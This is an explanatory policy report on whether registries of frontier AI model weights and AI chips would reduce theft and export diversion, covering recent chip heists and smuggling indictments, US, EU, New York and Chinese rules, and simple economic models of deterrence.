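# Registries for frontier AI model weights and compute, and their effect on theft and diversion

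## What a registry records, and how theft differs from diversion

A registry for frontier AI would keep a record of who holds the most capable AI models, or the chips that train them, and usually of where those models and chips are. Governments already keep registers of companies, medicines, chemicals and nuclear material. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser et al., 2024) proposes a national registry for frontier models, meaning the most capable of their time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) considers an international registry for chips. In the United States, the Chip Security Act has a narrower focus on checking where exported chips are.

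There is a decent case both that such a record would make theft and diversion rarer and that it would not. An inspector can use the record to check whether anything is missing from a building, and a chip with a traceable number is harder to resell. But the record also shows where valuable items are kept, which helps a thief who reads it, and a smuggler benefits if he can get a false entry into it.

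Here, theft means taking or copying an item without the holder's consent, and diversion means moving a lawfully acquired item to a user, place or use that its permission does not cover.

### Weights, chips and training compute

The model behind a chatbot is a very long calculation containing a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, software repeatedly runs text or other data through the calculation, measures how far the output is from what it should have been, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. When training stops, the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights, the code to run them and a suitable computer can use the model.

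An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built to do huge numbers of these multiplications at once. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and is a rough proxy for the model's capability. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and might sustain 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take about 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. That is roughly 8,000 years on one chip, or three months on 32,000. Sastry and colleagues likewise say that advanced training runs use tens of thousands of chips, housed in large data centres with their own power and cooling.

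Training a frontier model in secret therefore takes a great many chips, but somebody who copies the weights doesn't need the 8,000 chip-years. Sastry and colleagues point out that a single copy of a finished model runs on relatively little compute, and that outsiders will struggle to find the computer running it.

### Four rules that often go by one name

People use "registry" loosely for several rules that do different work.

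Registration only creates a record. A company that registers names an agent who can receive legal papers, so that anyone with a grievance knows whom to sue, but nobody judges whether the company is any good. A license is permission to do something, such as the one a doctor needs before seeing patients. McKernon and colleagues want AI models to be registered but argue against also requiring licenses, because they consider AI safety standards too immature for a regulator to enforce with confidence. They do want penalties for developers who fail to register, since the register will probably be inaccurate without them.

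Registration does not always prove ownership. An entry in a land register shows who owns a house, but a British car's registration certificate names the car's keeper and carries a warning that it is not proof of ownership. Ownership and use are even more separate for AI chips, because a finance company may own them, a cloud company may house them, and a third company may rent them by the hour from another country. Most AI development happens on rented chips, according to Sastry and colleagues, so a register of owners and addresses shows only part of who is using which chips, and a forbidden user could use a chip without it being moved from its registered address.

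The remaining rule is a duty to report loss, like a passport holder's duty to tell the issuing office if the passport disappears. The Los Angeles Times' *$11.4 million in Nvidia cargo reportedly stolen in Oakland heist* (2026) describes six pallets of Nvidia goods, bound for Texas, that never arrived after a truck collected them on August 29. Police received the report on September 13. Without a duty to report losses promptly, a register would have kept listing the goods in lawful hands for those fifteen days.

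Most chip proposals combine registration with some of the other rules. In the simplest version, from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), owners tell a central regulator which chips they have and where, and each sale requires an update. The same paper treats a register of data centres as a separate measure and suggests including those with at least one megawatt of power, or about 1,000 H100s. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would start the record at the factory and include each chip's declared purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) would track each chip until it is destroyed, and compares this record to the accounts that states keep of nuclear material.

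### A break-in and a resale

In December 2024, thieves took more than $7 million worth of Nvidia chips from a warehouse in Burlingame, California. The chips were within a day of their scheduled delivery to a Supermicro facility in San Jose (Rogelberg, *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy*, 2026). Eleven months later, federal prosecutors charged six men over this and other burglaries, which they say netted as much as $22 million (SFist, *Alleged SoCal Tech Burglar Crew Charged With Stealing $22 Million*, 2025). In an ordinary theft like this one, the victim knows the chips are missing and has every reason to call the police.

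The U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) describes an indictment for alleged diversion rather than theft. The defendants are presumed innocent. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers from a US manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, naming itself as the end user in the paperwork. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China without the licence that export rules required. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China this way in a few weeks of spring 2025. The Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes a second indictment, which alleges a similar use of false paperwork and third countries.

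In the alleged scheme, the manufacturer made its sales and the buyer received its servers, so neither had cause to complain. A registry therefore looks more useful against diversion than against burglary, because without a record and somebody to check it, the onward shipment might never come to light. But a registry is also easier to defeat in cases of diversion, because the diverting buyer fills in the record and, unlike a burgled owner, wants it to be wrong.

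Theft and diversion can be hard to tell apart. *Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million stolen*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the truck in Oakland posed as one from a food transport company, so somebody presumably handed over the pallets willingly. That is still theft, because consent obtained by deception isn't valid. Stolen goods can also end up in the same places as diverted goods. In Rogelberg's article, David Warrick of the supply-chain security firm Overhaul describes rings that move stolen hardware to countries under US export bans, including China, Russia and Iran. A registry that covered only lawful exporters would miss this traffic.

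### Counting chips and counting files

A chip is a physical object that can carry a number and can be in only one place. If the register lists 1,000 chips in a data centre and an inspector finds 992, the register shows the numbers of the missing eight and who last held them. In principle, the same method works for the whole world's stock, since the number of chips ever made must equal the number in known hands plus those destroyed and those missing. This requires knowing how many were made, which is feasible for advanced chips because few factories can make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* counts fewer than two dozen such factories as of 2023.

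*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that auditing a random sample of chips would probably be enough to detect diversion, because a frontier training run takes so many chips that a diverter would have to move them in bulk. If 1% of registered chips are missing and an inspector checks 300 at random, the chance that all 300 are in place is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

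The calculation assumes that the inspector can tell a registered chip from a lookalike. In the March 2026 case, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replica servers for inspection. Some stood in a warehouse for the manufacturer's own audit in August 2025, and some of the same replicas were later staged for a US Commerce Department inspection. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras caught one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Sastry and colleagues mention a better identifier than a sticker, the physically unclonable function, which uses a chip's tiny manufacturing irregularities as a fingerprint, but they regard marking chips cheaply and safely as an open problem.

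Counting does not work for model weights, which are easy to copy. For example, a model with one trillion parameters takes up one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte, or two terabytes at two bytes each. An ordinary portable drive can hold either. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so a steady connection of one gigabit per second can transfer it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

Suppose a register lists three authorised copies of a model's weights. If an intruder makes a fourth, an inspector will still find the three listed copies, each identical to the original, and no sign of the theft. The inspector would also miss diversion by a cloud company that lawfully hosts the model and passes a copy to somebody else, because the company would still have its authorised copy. Police can return stolen chips, and a data centre can remove a hacker who has been using its processors, but a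 model's owner who gets back the thief's drive cannot know that it held the only stolen copy. Sastry and colleagues score chips high on how easily outsiders can detect them, restrict access to them and measure them. They score trained models low on detection, medium on restricting access and low on measurement.

A register of weights could still state who may hold a copy, on what terms and with what security. It could also store a model fingerprint, a feature of the weights or of the model's behaviour that identifies the model even after alteration, so that an owner could recognise a copy that turned up elsewhere. The register would work by changing how holders behave or by identifying a copy after a theft. It could not reveal a theft through a missing item, because copying leaves the original in place. The model registry that McKernon and colleagues propose is intended instead to help governments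 know what frontier models can do, enforce and design rules, and build expertise.

### How a registry could reduce losses or add to them

On the helpful side:

- An inspector who compares the record with the racks can find a loss that the holder has overlooked or kept quiet.
- A serial number can tie a found item to a particular loss, as it did in Brazil, where Tom's Hardware reports that an online listing for a stolen graphics card showed the number and so linked the card to a missing shipment.
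- A company that must answer for any chip last recorded in its name has a reason to guard it and to look hard at its buyers, which is the deterrence argument in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.
- Goods that fail a check are harder to sell, and the card maker EVGA tried a private form of this after a truck robbery in 2021 by refusing warranty claims on the stolen cards, according to Roach, in *Robbers make off with a truckload's worth of GPUs in GTA-style heist*.

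On the harmful side:

- A leaked record could serve as a target list, much as the cargo manifests and schedules in hacked freight accounts already do for the hijackers in Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*.
- Officials who trust a tidy record may look less closely at what is in the warehouse, and so take false assurance from it.
- A stolen or smuggled chip that enters the record through a forged sale comes out with genuine papers.
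- Buyers who want no record may go underground, to smuggled chips or to older ones that never entered the register, a route that *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes for developers who want to pass a compute limit unseen.

Much of this does not apply well to weights. A thief who copies a model to run it needs no buyer, so making it unsaleable does not hurt him. The worry about a target list does apply, though in a different form. Anybody can name the leading AI developers, but few outsiders know how each one protects its files. McKernon and colleagues advise against recording detailed hardware locations, partly because attackers could use them, yet they would have developers describe the security measures around their weights, which might well be more useful to a thief. They ask that the registry be confidential and secure, but concede that governments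 have failed to protect sensitive records before. Sastry and colleagues have a similar worry about reports of compute use, which would be an unusually attractive target for commercial and state spies.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence would compare loss rates before and after a registry began with rates over the same years in a similar country without one. The loss figures would have to come from a source other than the registry, because a registry changes how many losses people report. For example, if there are 100 thefts a year and victims report half of them, the official figure is 50. If a registry with a reporting duty then cuts thefts to 80 and raises reporting to 90%, the official figure rises to 72. The registry would appear to have increased thefts by 44%, when it actually reduced them by 20%. A registry can also appear to prevent more losses than it does, if holders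 hide losses for which it would make them liable.

Researchers would also have to look for displacement, which is crime moving to another target, place or method when the original becomes harder. A drop in chips missing from registered data centres would not show that a registry had reduced total losses if more chips were going missing from trucks.

Nobody has yet measured how a registry of AI chips or models affects theft or diversion. A chip registry was still a proposal in April 2026, when *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated it feasible in the near term. Baseline data are also limited. Rogelberg reports that the data firm Verisk CargoNet counted 3,594 cargo thefts in 2025, but that total covers all kinds of freight, and estimates of smuggled AI chips span wide ranges. The baseline for theft of weights may be unknowable, because a developer can lose a copy without noticing.

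## Registration rules in force or proposed for AI models and chips

Developers of frontier models have to identify themselves to several governments, and the US government collects reports on some exports of AI chips. But no rule in force in the US or the EU creates a running record of who holds each chip or each copy of a model. A subsection of the Chip Security Act, which may become US law before the end of 2026, comes closest to requiring one.

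If someone copied a developer's weights or stole its chips, would any entry in the record become wrong, and would anyone have a duty to correct it? The answers help show what these rules could do about theft.

### Registries of models

Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly made an early case for registering models in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in July 2023. They argued that governments knew very little about the large models companies were building, and proposed that developers register these models and disclose details to the government in confidence. They aimed to give officials a starting point for regulation, and any protection for the weights would have been a side benefit.

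The following year, McKernon and colleagues designed a registry that would record a model's architecture and size, the compute and data used to train it, and its safety test results. These entries would all remain correct if a spy copied the model, so they would not reveal the theft.

McKernon and colleagues would enforce registration mainly by requiring third parties to use only registered models, which could hinder a thief. To sell ordinary businesses access to a stolen model, the thief would have to register it and describe the data and compute used to train it. The rule wouldn't stop an intelligence service that wants the model for its own use, or a gang whose customers don't care about registration. A careful fraudster might also get around it by registering the stolen weights as an improved version of an openly released model, since many developers lawfully build on such models. An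 official who had only the form would struggle to tell the difference.

### Executive Order 14110 and the export control on weights

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, came closer than any of these proposals to a register of who holds weights. Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports "on an ongoing basis" from companies developing the most powerful models. The interim threshold was 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Each company had to report its training activities, its safety test results, who owned and possessed the weights, and the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting them.

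A theft would not automatically have shown up in such a report, because the company would still have possessed its weights. Section 4.2 also did not explicitly require companies to report thefts. An honest company that knew of a theft would presumably have mentioned it when it next reported who possessed the weights, but that could have been some time later. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, proposed collecting the reports every quarter. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finalized that rule.

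The same section required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at 10¹⁵ operations a second each. That is a hundred times the 1,000-chip floor that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests for a register of data centres. Because the report gave a total for the site rather than a list of chips, the loss of 1,000 H100s from a cluster at the threshold would have changed the reported figure by 1%, which an operator could easily attribute to broken hardware.

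In its last weeks, the Biden administration also tried to control weights through export law. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or AI Diffusion Rule, put an export control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The government would have learned from licence applications where developers wanted to send their weights. The rule would have done little against theft, because a hacker copying a model to a server abroad would not apply for a licence. At most, it would have given prosecutors another charge. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it formally removed most of it, including the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). US developers therefore no longer have this reason to tell the government where their weights go.

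### Europe's list and New York's register

Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks if its general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Act treats such a model as posing a "systemic risk" unless the company can show otherwise. The Commission must publish a list of these models and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. A public list of this kind gives a thief very little useful information, but it doesn't help catch one either, because its entries stay accurate after a model is copied.

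The EU deals with theft in a separate article, Article 55, which requires the same companies to protect their models and the physical infrastructure behind them with adequate cybersecurity. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The 2025 code of practice, which companies may follow to show that they comply, classes the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. Companies that sign the code must send a first report within five days of learning of such a breach.

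New York's RAISE Act, under which registration began in November 2026, registers companies rather than models. A large frontier developer files a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services that identifies the company and its main owners. The rest of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. This deadline is shorter than the European one, but the rule probably covers fewer thefts. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 made theft of weights reportable if it gave evidence of an increased risk of serious harm. Amendments in 2026 brought the act close to California's SB 53, under which exfiltration of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If New York's regulators apply the same test, developers will not have to report a theft of weights that has not yet killed or injured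 anyone.

Since August 2023, China has required providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion to file with the internet regulator, which publishes the names of the services it has accepted. This list too covers services and companies but does not record who holds a copy of the weights.

The deadlines in Europe and New York start only when the company learns of the incident. A company with poor logs of who downloads its weights may never learn of a theft, and so may never report it. If reports are embarrassing, the duty to report also gives the company a small reason not to look. The European duty to secure the model counters that incentive, and probably prevents more theft than the published list does.

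### Chip registries on paper

The chip proposals focus far more on custody. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a system for checking that nobody trains a large model in breach of agreed rules. Chips would occasionally log a trace of the weights held in their memory, developers would keep evidence of how they trained each model, and inspectors would compare the two. The system would fail if a developer could gather enough chips that the inspectors didn't know about, so Shavit also proposes a directory of chip owners, starting at the factories.

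In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keep a register of exported AI chips and inspect a random sample of them. Sastry and colleagues considered an international register, to which producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer.

All of these records would become wrong if a chip went missing, whereas a model registry's entries would stay correct if the weights were stolen. But somebody still has to notice the error, and a buyer who diverts chips won't report it. A chip register would therefore do little against smuggling without inspections or some other check on the holder.

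### The Chip Security Act, section by section

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate version of the *Chip Security Act* on 8 May 2025. The bill would cover advanced chips that are already subject to export controls, and the servers that contain them. Nearly all of its substantive provisions are in section 4.

Under subsection (a), the Commerce Secretary must, within 180 days of enactment, require every covered product to have a mechanism for verifying its location before anyone exports it, re-exports it, or transfers it within a foreign country. The mechanism may use software, firmware, hardware or physical means, and the Secretary need only require techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment.

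The subsection also requires anyone licensed or otherwise authorised to export a product to tell BIS promptly if they obtain credible information that the product is somewhere other than the location given in the application, that it has gone to a different user, or that somebody has tampered with it or tried to. Tampering includes attempts to disable or fool the location check.

Subsection (c) contains the registry, which allows the Secretary to verify who owns an exported product and where it is, keep a record of each covered product's location and current end user, and require licence holders to supply the information. The end user is the person or organisation named as the final user of an exported item.

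In a case like the one alleged in the March 2026 indictment, the servers would have had some way of showing that they had left the buyer's premises. The manufacturer would have had to report the move once it learned of it, and officials could have looked up which other servers the same buyer was supposed to have.

The act has large gaps, however. The Secretary "may" keep the record but doesn't have to. The duty to supply information falls on people with a licence or other authorisation, so a data centre that merely bought the chips might not have to supply any. Chips already abroad need no location mechanism until somebody lawfully transfers them again. The act also concerns exports, and the thefts in Burlingame and Oakland both involved goods bound for American addresses, so neither owner would have had to report the loss. A manufacturer might fit the location mechanism to all its chips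 to save trouble, which could incidentally help to find stolen ones.

Subsection (c) also has no rule about who may see the record. The section's only instruction on privacy is for the Secretary to prioritise confidentiality when implementing a second round of mechanisms.

For the second round, subsection (b) requires the Secretary, with the Secretary of Defense, to assess further measures within a year, including ways to verify what chips are computing and ways to alter the functioning of illicitly acquired chips. The assessment must estimate what it would cost an adversary to defeat each method at scale, and consider whether the method would introduce new vulnerabilities. Any measures the Secretary finds appropriate become mandatory for exports within two years of the assessment. Subsection (d) adds annual reports, which must consider whether the government could relax export controls for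 chips with good security.

### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its own version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It similarly combined location verification, reports of diversion and a study of further safeguards (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). Supporters then tried to add the measure to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. By November the Senate's version of that bill contained the Chip Security Act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). The version the House had passed contained no comparable chip provisions (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026), so negotiators had to resolve the difference.

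On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval that negotiators needed to attach the act to the defence package, according to unnamed people who spoke to the journalist Eastland. As of 4 December 2026 the act is still a bill, and both chambers have to pass the package and the president has to sign it. If that happens in December and the 180-day deadline is unchanged, the location requirement would have to be in place by about mid-2027.

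Negotiators have not released the final text, so it is not yet certain that the registry will remain in the bill. Eastland's sources describe the changes to the bill as minimal, which makes it slightly more likely that subsection (c) remains. But Eastland also describes a requirement for a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism, and inventory monitoring does not appear in the 2025 text, so some of the bill may have been redrafted. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a supporter, described the aim as tagging exported chips "so we can tell what country" they go to. A law that did only this would detect a server moved from Malaysia to China but miss one transferred to a prohibited user within Malaysia, which a record of end users might reveal.

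### The dispute over whether it would work

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the House version, responded in a November interview with MIT Technology Review. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, but never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed it.

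One politician's memory of a private conversation is weak evidence, but Nvidia's products support the same conclusion. In December 2025 the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, and it confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in. Eastland reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the US to adopt the software so that the US government could audit where their processors are.

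Nvidia can therefore probably locate chips whose owners cooperate. The association's complaint that the technology is untested has more force when the chips are held by smugglers, who don't cooperate. Location checks often work by timing a chip's replies to servers at known places, and how well they resist cheating is a technical question.

The objection that the requirements are unworkable is weaker for the Senate text, because the Secretary would only have to require techniques that are feasible at enactment. The greater risk may be that the law requires too little. Infobae describes a version that would accept inspections, sworn statements from companies, or a signal that the chip sends when it connects. MIT Technology Review considers the signal the hardest to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University found in September that it was also the cheapest.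 A sworn statement would add little in a case like the one alleged in March 2026, where the buyer had supposedly already falsified its paperwork.

Nvidia also disputes the need for the law. In October it told MIT Technology Review that the diversion the authorities and the press had found was insignificant compared with the capacity China already has. Even the $510 million of servers in the March 2026 indictment could be a small share of China's total capacity.

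Foster thinks the act doesn't go far enough, because it would show where a diverted chip is but wouldn't let anyone switch it off. He plans to propose a stricter bill next year, under which operators would need a licence for advanced processors and each processor would have to verify its licence before coming online. This requirement could do more against ordinary theft than any register, because a stolen chip that won't start is worth little to a buyer. Whoever controls the licences could also shut down other people's data centres, and foreign customers may well object.

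### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

US export law did not previously restrict customers who rent chips in a data centre, and a record of end users would normally omit them too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites earlier BIS guidance that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS changed this on 19 November 2026 with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries.

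The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, close to the 750 given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

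A cluster of 750 H100s running at 40% of its maximum speed would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. A Chinese company that stayed just under the threshold could therefore train a model close to the EU's 10²⁵ line in that time, but would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶.

The exporter's knowledge depends on what the data centre discloses. BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre won't provide enough information, the government will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's reading in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

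The obligation also applies after the chips are sold. A data centre that starts renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies needs a licence even if it took no part in the original export, as Morrison Foerster explain. Data centres that were already providing significant capacity to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, is exempt if the exporter files a report.

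None of this amounts to a registry, because many different exporters hold the customer records. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres. The rule adds up capacity across "linked" data centres, which share workloads or balance resources, so it would count these ten separately, and each is below the threshold. A central register of customers would show one company with 7,000 chips, which exporters cannot see because each has records of only its own buyers.

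Under BIS's interim final rule, monthly reports from exporters give the government one regular source of information. The rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files the monthly reports, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). These reports could become the start of a register, but they can show only where chips went unless somebody later checks that the chips are still there.

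BIS's narrower licence requirement may also leave a gap in the Chip Security Act's register. It replaced the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, so the destination alone no longer triggers a licence for an ordinary sale to Germany, for example. Subsection (c) of the Act would collect information from people with a licence or other authorisation. Unless the final text defines "authorisation" broadly or the Commerce Department interprets it that way, chips sold to Germany might never enter the register, and smugglers could look for buyers there.

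The rule may also not survive in its present form. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. WilmerHale notes that the bureau earlier pressed for a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate rented computing. Kasanmascheff reports that the House has passed the bill, but it isn't law. A company challenging the rule in court could cite that earlier position against the bureau.

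Countries that receive the chips may supply some of the missing information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. Officials could compare the imports with US export figures. Electricity use is a rough check on whether the chips are still in the building, since 1,000 H100s need about a megawatt. If a data centre has imported 10,000 H100s but draws only two megawatts, some of the chips may be elsewhere, or they may be idle.

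| Rule or proposal | Status on 4 December 2026 | What goes on record, and who sees it | Effect of a theft or diversion on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly's model registry | Proposal, 2023 | Details of large models, for the government in confidence | None |
| McKernon and colleagues' model registry | Proposal, 2024 | Architecture, size, compute, data, test results and security measures, for the government in confidence | None, but a thief could not openly sell an unregistered model to law-abiding firms |
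| Executive Order 14110, section 4.2 | Revoked, January 2025 | Ownership, possession and protection of weights, plus location and size of very large clusters, for the federal government | None for copied weights, unless the developer mentions the theft; a slightly lower total for stolen chips |
| AI Diffusion Rule, control on weights | Rescinded, November 2026; never enforced | Licence applications for exports of closed weights, for BIS | None |
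| EU AI Act, Articles 52 and 55 | In force | Public list of models with systemic risk; separate incident reports to the AI Office | None on the list; signatories to the code of practice report known thefts of weights within five days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Registration open; other duties from January 2027 | Identity and main owners of large developers, for the state | None in the register; an incident report probably only if somebody comes to harm |
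| Shavit's directory of chip owners | Proposal, 2023 | Owners of AI chips, for inspectors | Chips missing at inspection |
| Fist and Grunewald's chip register | Proposal, 2023 | Exported AI chips, for BIS | Chips missing from a random sample |
| Sastry and colleagues' international chip registry | Proposal, 2024 | Transfers of AI chips between producers, sellers and resellers | Chips missing, if somebody checks |
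| Chip Security Act, Senate text | Cleared for the defence bill; not yet law | Optional record of location and end user, for the Commerce Department; no access rule for the record | Licence holders report known diversion abroad; thefts inside the US fall outside the act |
| Commerce rule on remote access | In force since 19 November 2026 | Customer checks in exporters' files; monthly reports on some sales to five countries | None for stolen chips; a forbidden tenant may appear in an exporter's file |

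## What the economics of crime and smuggling predicts

None of these rules has a track record against theft or smuggling, so economic theory is a reasonable basis for a forecast. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, proposed that a person commits a crime when he expects to gain more from it than from using the same time and money elsewhere. On this view, criminals have much the same motives as other people and differ mainly in their costs and benefits. The theory probably fits a broker who diverts AI servers better than it fits a man who starts a bar fight, since the broker is running a business and presumably tracks his profits.

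### When smuggling pays

Suppose a smuggler buys a shipment of chips for 100 and can resell it in a restricted country for 175. Let p be the chance that officials catch him, in which case he loses the goods and pays a fine, F. He makes 75 if he gets through and loses 100 + F if he doesn't, so smuggling pays on average as long as

(1 − p) × 75 > p × (100 + F)

which is the same as p < 75 / (175 + F). With no fine, the break-even value of p is about 43%. With a fine of 400, it is about 13%. A smuggler who expects only to lose the goods will therefore carry on even if officials catch two shipments in five, while a one-in-seven chance is enough to deter a smuggler who expects the fine as well.

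This calculation assumes that the smuggler cares only about his average profit, but Becker's version allows for attitudes to risk. The offender's expected satisfaction is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where Y is his income if he gets away with it, f is the punishment in money terms, and U converts money into satisfaction. Here Y is 75 and f is 175 + F. If the offender likes risk, a 10% rise in p deters him more than a 10% rise in f, and if he dislikes risk the reverse holds. Becker cites two studies of seven American felonies in which the chance of punishment usually mattered more than its size. That would favour a registry, which mainly raises p, over higher fines. But the studies date from the 1960s, and a company that resells servers may dislike risk more than a burglar does.

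### Which terms a registry changes

A registry can raise the probability of detection, p, by giving inspectors a list to check hardware racks against, but only if somebody uses it. Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, describes a similar weakness in schemes where private inspectors abroad verify the value of goods before they ship. Customs officers at the destination still collect the duty, and they can ignore the inspectors' reports.

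A record can also raise the expected fine by showing who last held a missing chip. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes licences that name the chips, their recipient and any intended transfers, with fines, criminal charges or a ban on future shipments if chips are found with unauthorised holders. A ban would be a heavy penalty for a cloud company that needs new chips every year, but almost no penalty for a shell company set up for a single deal.

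The speed of detection matters too. According to *5G CATS* (2026), investigators in recent smuggling cases pieced the diversion together from shipping and payment records months or years later. By then the smuggler has sold the goods, so he keeps his 75 and risks only the fine. His break-even p becomes 75/F, or about 19% with a fine of 400. If the fine is below 75, he will smuggle even when he is certain officials will find out. A registry that inspectors check every month could therefore deter more smuggling than one they check every two years, even if both eventually expose the same number of cases.

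The break-even p is different for theft, because a burglar doesn't pay for the goods. If he spends 10 on preparation, sells the chips for the full 175 and faces the same fine of 400, his break-even p is 165/575, or about 29%, more than twice the smuggler's. If he has to sell to a fence for 60, it drops to about 11%.

Somebody who copies model weights is even harder to deter, because he usually still has a copy after the police catch him. If the copy is worth 175 to him, the break-in costs 10 and the fine is 400, his break-even p is 165/400, or about 41%. No p would deter a foreign intelligence service that no court can fine. A registry would barely raise p anyway, because copying leaves nothing missing. The theory therefore predicts that a registry of weights would deter little theft, except perhaps by holding developers to a security standard that makes break-ins more expensive.

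### The resale channel

A registry can make stolen goods hard to sell, as its advocates often hope, only if buyers check it and fear the consequences of ignoring it. A buyer who looks up a serial number and finds that the chip is stolen, but knows that nobody will seize it, only has a reason to negotiate a lower price.

Suppose a chip is worth 175 to a buyer, and an inspector has a 20% chance of finding it, confiscating it and charging him a penalty of 100. The buyer will pay at most 175 − 0.2 × 275 = 120, which cuts the smuggler's margin from 75 to 20. With a fine of 400, the smuggler's break-even probability of being caught (p) falls from 13% to about 4%, while the burglar's falls only from 29% to 21%. A lower resale price hurts the smuggler more because he has already spent 100 on the goods.

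Smuggling is also the case in which the resale channel is most likely to fail. If the buyer is in a country that does not enforce the export rule, his risk of losing the chip is close to zero and the price stays at 175. The registry can then deter the smuggler only by raising p before the goods arrive. A licence check at start-up, like the one Foster proposes, could restore some of the buyer's risk, but a registry alone does not.

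There is little direct evidence on how buyers behave. *Private Protection against Crime when Property Value is Private Information* (Baumann and Friehe, 2012) cites a US government analysis of marked car parts, which found that thefts of marked cars fell while thefts of unmarked cars rose. This is what one would expect if marked parts were harder to sell, but also if thieves thought the marks would help to convict them, so the finding does not show which explanation is right.

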